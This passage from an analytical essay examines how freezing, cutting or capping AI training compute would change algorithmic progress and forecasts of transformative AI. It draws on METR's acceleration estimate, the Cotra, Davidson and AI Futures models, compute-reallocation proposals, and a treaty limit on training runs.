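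Experiments could test some of these claims. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. But to find out how well discoveries transfer to the frontier, someone would have to pay for a frontier-scale training run.

### Working with a tenth of the compute

The bottleneck also determines how much the size of the fixed compute stock matters. A 2026 analysis compared two companies whose research compute stops growing. One keeps all of its compute, while the other loses nine tenths, with the cut spread evenly across experiments, AI researchers and training. Simulations with the AI Futures Model, a model for forecasting the automation of AI research, suggest that the second company would take about six times as long (80% range: 3.5 to 8) to get from one level of capability to the next.

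The usual formula for effective compute, E = C × A, can give the wrong answer for such a cut if C is all the compute a company has ever used for training. Multiplying that total by A, the efficiency of today's methods, treats past training as if it had used those methods. Suppose a company has put 10^27 FLOP into its best model and has only 10^26 FLOP a year left for training. If its methods become three times as efficient, the formula triples its effective compute to 3 × 10^27. But the company can use the new methods only in new training, so a year of training adds at most 3 × 10^26 and brings the total to at most 1.3 × 10^27.

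Dividing C by ten would be wrong too, because the company still has its best model and can keep training it. The analysis instead adds up training as it happens:

yearly increase in E = A × yearly training compute

Progress falls to a tenth of its previous speed immediately after the cut. It then recovers as better methods make each year's training worth more, until E grows as fast as A. In the long run, E also grows as fast as A if a company freezes its yearly training compute without cutting it, so the distinction matters mainly for sudden cuts.

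The lasting slowdown, N, depends on two quantities:

N = (m × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

Here m is the factor by which losing 90% of compute slows research when both companies have equally good methods, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. The smaller company has less compute to train with, so it needs better methods to reach the same capability as the larger one. When β is close to zero, these better methods are no harder to find, and the slowdown N equals m. When β is very large, they are so hard to find that N approaches 10. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, m is about 3.2. With a β of 0.53, one of the cases in the previous section, N is then about 4.7.

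The sixfold estimate comes from a model in which a shortage of experiments severely holds back AI researchers, so it is not independent evidence for a compute bottleneck. The strength of that effect comes from a poll of people who work on AI. The estimate may also be too low because it treats training as one continuous run. Some improvements require developers to restart training from scratch, which would take the smaller company far longer.

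### How much AI speeds up research today

Evidence from AI companies can show whether AI labor is speeding up research, but not how far that labor would make up for flat compute, because the companies' compute has kept growing.

The largest measured effect is at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

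Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) relays two possible reasons for this lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

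A doubling also seems too large to come from efficiency alone. If software efficiency used to improve 3× a year and training compute 5×, effective compute grew 15× a year. Doubling that pace in log terms would mean 225× a year, so with compute still growing 5×, efficiency would have to improve 45×. The 1.4-fold estimate implies a more believable 9×. Another possible explanation for the doubling is that scores on well-specified tasks now rise more steeply with effective compute, perhaps because of reinforcement learning.

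Doubling the pace of progress would take an even larger increase in research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that software progress would need to be two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. With Ho and Whitfill's smaller weight for labor, the range of four to nine would become 8 to 27. By this reasoning, doubling the pace again without faster growth in compute would require multiplying labor many times over again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR has seen no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far.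 That supports the optimists, but a company whose compute keeps growing is also less likely to run into a bottleneck.

Counts of code are weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculates that such an increase means researchers get more than twice as much done, assuming the new code is as good as the old (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree.

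In July 2026, Epoch AI published data on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each accepted change without AI. For 41 core contributors, the share of working days with changes estimated at more than 24 hours of work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The 2% was only two days out of 101, and the share was about 1% for the rest of 2025, so most of the rise came in 2026. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have written less code or chosen simpler changes. The data also cover only programming on one product, and such programming is only part of AI research and needs little compute for experiments.

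In an interview published on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credited recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He gave no rate in that remark, and faster releases don't necessarily mean faster gains in capability.

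## Arrival dates for transformative AI under flat compute

To turn a yearly efficiency gain into an arrival date, a forecaster also needs the remaining distance, meaning how many times more effective compute transformative AI would take than the best models have now. If the distance is D and efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, then under flat compute

years needed = log D / log a

The table applies this formula to a distance of 1,000×, a round number used only for illustration. The times are new calculations from published yearly rates, not published forecasts. For comparison, the table also gives the time needed if training compute keeps growing 5× a year.

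| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis for the rate | Years to gain 1,000×, flat compute | Years if compute grows 5× a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | Ho's estimate for matching a capability | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 3× | Fall in pre-training compute, 2012–2023 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 2.23× | Gundlach and colleagues, with compute growing | 8.6 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 1.57× | Better recipes and datasets, 2019–2025 | 15 | 3.4 | 12 |
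| 1.3× | Methods after the Transformer, at 10^18 FLOP | 26 | 3.7 | 23 |

A forecaster who mistakes Ho's 10× catch-up rate for the frontier rate would expect to wait three years. If the frontier improves only 1.57× a year, the wait is fifteen years. In this example, the forecaster's estimate is twelve years too short, an error ten times as long as the delay they expected the freeze to cause.

The distance matters as much as the rate. Cutting the distance from 1,000× to 32× halves every time in the table, and raising the yearly gain from 3× to 9× would also halve the flat-compute wait. At 3× a year, a distance of 32× takes about three years and a distance of 1,000,000× takes nearly thirteen.

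The formula also assumes that efficiency keeps improving at a constant rate. This is most plausible if only the largest training run stops growing and developers keep expanding their experiments. If experiment compute is flat too, the law of motion for research gives far longer times. With a starting rate of 3× a year and no contribution from extra staff, gaining 1,000× would take about 1,200 years if λ = 1 and 65 years if λ = 0.5. These are not forecasts, because so much else would change over such periods. But they imply that in a complete freeze, a 1,000× gain would take at least decades unless more researchers, human or AI, made up for the missing compute.

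### Cotra's and Davidson's models

Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when a developer could afford that much. It also estimated future algorithmic progress and converted it into an equivalent increase in training compute. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

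Cotra assumed that software progress would halve the compute requirement roughly every two to three years, a gain of about 1.3× to 1.4× a year. At that pace, a 1,000-fold gain takes 20 to 30 years. The assumed rate was well below the catch-up rates that people quote today, but close to the lowest rates from training experiments at equal compute. By 2022, Cotra's median estimate for transformative AI had moved to around 2040.

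Davidson's Full Takeoff Model keeps a compute requirement based on the brain and adds the effect of AI on research. It divides AI research and development into many tasks. AI automates more of them as effective compute grows, and the forecaster chooses how much effective compute separates 20% automation from full automation. Growth in software efficiency depends on research labor and experiment compute instead of following a fixed yearly rate, and ideas get harder to find, much as in the law of motion that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker later used.

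With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. Updated inputs give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings.

Cotra's and Davidson's models each multiply physical compute by a single efficiency factor, without separating catch-up gains from frontier-advancing gains. But both models estimate the compute needed for a system nobody has built, and only frontier-advancing gains can lower that requirement. Updating the efficiency factor with a catch-up rate would therefore make the forecast date too early. This might explain part of the revision to Davidson's dates, although faster growth in physical compute would have made them earlier anyway.

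In Cotra's model, software progress is a separate assumption and could continue while compute is frozen. In Davidson's model, freezing the compute used for experiments also slows software progress, unless automated researchers compensate.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland and published the scenario *AI 2027*. Its model, which it released in December 2025, starts from trends in AI performance instead of the human brain. It follows one leading company through several milestones:

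- An Automated Coder is good enough that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can replace the company's entire human research staff.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The third milestone is the closest to transformative AI. The model also includes superintelligence, defined as AI far beyond the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

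The forecaster first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The original version did this by extending METR's time-horizon trend to a length that seemed sufficient for the job. The model then projects the company's compute and workforce. It combines experiment compute, coding labor and "research taste" (the ability to choose and interpret experiments well) into a quantity called research effort. Research effort raises software efficiency, with diminishing returns, and effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by training compute. As AI becomes more capable, it adds to coding labor and research taste, which speeds up further research.

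Compute assumptions have a large effect on the dates. With Lifland's median settings, the group's earlier model, behind *AI 2027*, gave January 2027 for a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder, while the new one gave December 2031. About one of the five extra years came from projecting slower growth in compute and staff, and another from counting experiment compute, not just labor, as an input to research. About two more came from estimating a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, partly because the earlier model had left out diminishing returns.

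How much progress remains is even less certain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less additional progress than the last.

The horizon that an Automated Coder would need is also a guess. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Under Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate of how horizons grow with effective compute, reaching a horizon a third as long takes about an eleventh of the effective compute. With flat compute, that revision would bring the milestone 2.2 years closer if efficiency improves 3× a year, and more than five years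 closer if it improves 1.57× a year.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accepted that it was unclear what time horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to estimate how far away an Automated Coder is, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer the uplift method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was doubling engineers' speed, that the part of the uplift above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of about 20×.

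These inputs imply that the milestone is about 21 months away at the current pace, but the estimate doesn't directly measure software's share of that pace. Reported uplift may also be too high, since some of it is based on employees' own impressions.

### The forecasts in 2026

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because of faster growth in time horizons and better coding agents. The August update shortened the timelines slightly further.

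The largest change came on November 10, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had shown less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

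All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters had not worked out why their model had been wrong, which is a reason for caution about using it to predict the next few years.

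These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development and that compute keeps growing. They also rely heavily on evidence from one company, much of which outsiders can't check.

### The model's dates when compute stops growing

The developers have also run the AI Futures Model with no growth in training or experiment compute. They used earlier settings of Kokotajlo's, under which the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 if compute keeps growing.

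| Date when compute stops growing | Automated Coder | Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 lengthens the wait for the Automated Coder from about three years to about twelve. Stopping it two years later lengthens the wait from about 1.2 years to 2.2, because the company has more chips by then and much less progress left to make. The later freeze still delays superintelligence by several years, because the stage after the Automated Coder also takes longer.

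The fourfold slowdown from the 2027 freeze has two causes of roughly equal size. Training compute contributes about half of the growth in effective compute, so stopping its growth halves progress. The lack of new experiment compute then slows software progress to about half its usual speed, averaged over the first twelve years.

The second effect can be estimated from the model's parameters. Surveys and interviews suggest that ten times more experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. Experiment compute has been growing around 3× a year, and the developers expect that to slow to 2× by 2030 if highly capable AI has not arrived. This growth multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 each year, while growth in human labor multiplies it by only 1.1 to 1.2. In log terms, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from experiment compute.

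If compute stops growing, software progress gradually slows to about 30% of the speed it would otherwise have had. The decline takes years because researchers still have all their existing chips. Because the company keeps hiring, progress slows less than under the compute-only law of motion, in which it keeps slowing toward zero.

This approximation leaves out automation. AI labor would replace some of the missing research effort, but in the full model, extra coding labor can raise research effort at most 15-fold. The developers thought the omissions might roughly cancel out in the 2027 case.

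Better research taste has no such fixed limit, but it usually doesn't produce runaway progress either. The December version simulated what would happen after full automation if research taste improved while compute and coding stayed the same. At the median settings, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed took 20% longer than the one before. The doublings sped up in 38% of simulations, so acceleration on a fixed stock of chips is a substantial possibility in the model, but not the most likely outcome.

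### Catch-up gains in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model doesn't separate catch-up gains from frontier-advancing gains either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines software efficiency by the training compute needed to reach an equal level of capability, as catch-up studies do. Software accounts for more than half of the progress toward human-level AI in most simulations. If the assumed software rate includes catch-up gains, the model will understate the effect of a compute freeze.

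The error affects this model less than it affects Cotra's or Davidson's, because this model's overall rate of progress is based on the best AI systems. In the August version, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index was 161 and rising 15 points a year. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points, and software research provides the rest of the yearly gain. A wrong software rate changes how the 15 points are divided between compute and software, but not the total.

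Suppose training compute grows 5× a year. If software efficiency improves 3× a year, software accounts for 41% of the growth in effective compute, or about 6 of the 15 points. If it improves 1.57× a year, software accounts for 22%, or about 3 points. If training compute stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, a year of current progress would take about two and a half years in the first case and four and a half in the second.

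The same correction applies to the 2027 freeze. The original calculation attributed about half of total progress to software and then halved the speed of software progress. With a 41% software share, the three-year wait for an Automated Coder becomes about 15 years instead of 12. With a 22% share, it becomes about 27 years, or longer, because software progress would still be slowing after the first 12 years. These figures don't account for the evidence from late 2026 that AI is already speeding up research.

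The correction's effect on a model's dates depends on how the model sets the distance to a milestone. Suppose two forecasters both expect a milestone in three years, with compute growing 5× a year and software efficiency 3×, which implies a distance of 3,375× in effective compute. They then learn that software efficiency at the frontier has been improving only 1.57× a year.

| How the forecaster set the distance | Corrected distance | Wait if compute keeps growing | Wait under flat compute |
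|---|---|---|---|
| By extending a trend in the best models' performance | 484× | 3.0 years | 14 years |
| By estimating a fixed compute requirement, as with the brain | 3,375× | 3.9 years | 18 years |

Before the correction, both forecasters expected to wait 7.4 years under flat compute. The first keeps the three-year date because the performance trend has not changed, so slower growth in effective compute implies that less of it is needed to reach transformative AI. The second has to move both dates. Trend-based models can therefore predict the near future well while compute keeps growing, even with the wrong software rate, and fail only when that growth stops, so their recent accuracy does not test their flat-compute forecasts.

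| Model | Basis for the distance | Response of software progress to a freeze | Separates catch-up gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Compute to train a system like the human brain | None; progress is a separate assumption | No |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | The same, plus a gap between partial and full automation | Slows if experiment compute is flat | No |
| AI Futures Model | Trends in time horizon, coding uplift and revenue | Slows if experiment compute is flat | No, but frontier trends set the overall pace |

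The August version also simulates the leading model's training run explicitly, so the company has to use compute on new training before a better algorithm improves its model. This somewhat slows progress after automation and makes the simulation more suitable for testing limits on compute.

### A freeze close to the milestone

If the November forecasts are right, very little distance remains. For example, if a Superhuman AI Researcher is nine months away and effective compute grows 15× a year, the remaining distance is about 7.6×. With flat training compute, covering that distance would take 1.8 years at 3× a year, 4.5 years at 1.57× and nearly eight years at 1.3×. The delays would be about one to seven years, compared with about four to 23 years for a distance of 1,000×. AI researchers that are already nearly good enough would probably shorten the delays further.

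Cutting compute has a different effect from freezing it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies limit the share of their compute used to make AI more capable, and use more of it for serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

In Larsen and Dean's example of a company's accounts, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, so a 15% limit would cut capabilities compute by about three quarters. But if the company's total compute kept growing at 4× a year, 15% of the total would equal the original amount of capabilities compute after about a year. The estimated delay is close to that recovery time, though Larsen and Dean stress that they published quickly and are not confident in the details. Growth would resume from a lower starting point under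 a limit on share alone, but the growth lost under flat compute would never be recovered.

### A cap below existing models

A government could also set the limit below the size of training runs that have already happened. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) still lists this proposal among the possible international deals as of December.

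The 10^24 FLOP limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much compute, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about five times as much. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or 500 times the limit. Undisclosed runs may be larger.

Under such a cap, catch-up gains would matter again for the best new models, because developers would be trying to reproduce existing capabilities with smaller training runs. The same formula as before gives the time needed to close a 500-fold gap.

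| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis for the rate | Years to close a 500-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20× | Scher's central estimate, which includes distilled models | 2.1 |
| 10× | Ho's estimate for matching a capability | 2.7 |
| 3× | The rate the proposed agreement uses | 5.7 |
| 1.57× | Better recipes and datasets, at equal compute | 14 |
| 1.3× | Methods after the Transformer, at 10^18 FLOP | 24 |

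The exact size of the largest run matters less than the rate. If the true gap is 1,000-fold rather than 500-fold, the first row rises from 2.1 years to 2.3 and the 3× row from 5.7 to 6.3. The calculation assumes that the largest run produced the best model and used current methods. Grok 4 is more than a year old and no longer the best model, so matching it would take less than the full 500-fold gain. The full gain would be needed to match a newer model of the same size.

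### Existing models as teachers

The fast rates in that table depend on distillation. The agreement aims to preserve access to current AI applications, so strong existing models would remain in use, and developers of capped models could train on their outputs unless a rule prevented it. Without distillation, these developers would have to close the gap by improving their own methods and data, and the lower rows would apply.

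Even with teachers, a rate of 20× a year is uncertain over such a large gap. In Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models, the newer one matched the older with 11 times less training compute, a far smaller reduction than a factor of 500. Small students also tend to perform worse than their teachers. A regulator would also have to decide whether the compute spent running a teacher counts toward the student's limit. If it does, a developer can produce less teaching material.

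Once capped models match the old frontier, they can no longer improve by distilling from its models, and further progress depends on gains that advance the frontier. Suppose the compute needed to match existing models falls 20× a year, with 3× coming from better methods and the rest from distillation. Capped models would then match the old frontier after 2.1 years. By that time, better methods alone would make a 10^24 FLOP run equivalent to a run of about 10^25 FLOP today, so a model trained without a teacher would still need about 50 times as much compute to match the old frontier.

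The timeline from here depends on whether developers can improve the distilled model with new methods as easily as they could improve the original. If they can, the frontier starts advancing 3× a year immediately, and capped models are 1,000× beyond the old frontier after 8.4 years. If they can't, capped models stay at the old frontier until methods alone have closed the 500-fold gap, which takes 5.7 years. Gaining a further 1,000× then takes until year 12.

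The truth probably lies between these cases. Reinforcement learning starts from an existing model and can find solutions its teacher never produced. But a small model has less capacity to learn new skills, and larger models had higher performance ceilings in the reinforcement learning experiments that tested this. Either way, access to teachers lets developers recover existing capabilities years sooner, but has a smaller effect, possibly none, on when they surpass those capabilities.

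Teacher models also matter when a cap doesn't cover every country. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distill from. A global cap with no exceptions would stop all teachers from improving. If only one country had a cap, foreign developers could still train stronger teachers, so developers under the cap could keep making catch-up gains for longer.

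### Whether a cap also needs limits on research

Scher and colleagues want the agreement to postpone superintelligence for as long as safety work requires, potentially for decades. Of the rates in the table, only 1.3× a year would keep capped models below the current frontier for more than two decades. At 3× or 20× a year, they would reach it within six years. The agreement would therefore also ban some research into AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues think the agreement as a whole would be sufficient if it took effect today, but warn that new methods could weaken it.

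The lower threshold shows why they worry about methods. The agreement would allow groups of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Running at 30% of their top speed, 16 chips would perform 10^22 FLOP in about 24 days, but would need more than six years for 10^24. If training efficiency improved 3× a year, an unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP would match a current run of 10^24 after 4.2 years. With access to teacher models and a 20× rate, it would take a year and a half. Lowering both thresholds each year would offset these gains, but the limits would soon apply to ordinary academic work.

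Forethought thinks the case for banning research is weaker than the 3× rate suggests, because much of that progress came from methods that depend on scale, so the rate would probably fall if training runs were fixed at 10^24 FLOP. This argument is strongest for pre-training and weaker for distillation, which works well in small models and might fall outside a research ban aimed at new algorithms.

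The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan proposes the opposite policy. It would deliberately slow algorithmic progress while expanding the largest runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035, or about 4.6× a year, which is close to the recent trend. Forethought doubts that governments could hold back algorithms while compute grows, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice and more valuable. Even if governments stopped algorithmic progress completely, growth in physical compute alone would increase effective compute 1,000-fold in about four and a half years, sooner than efficiency gains of 3× a year would with flat compute.
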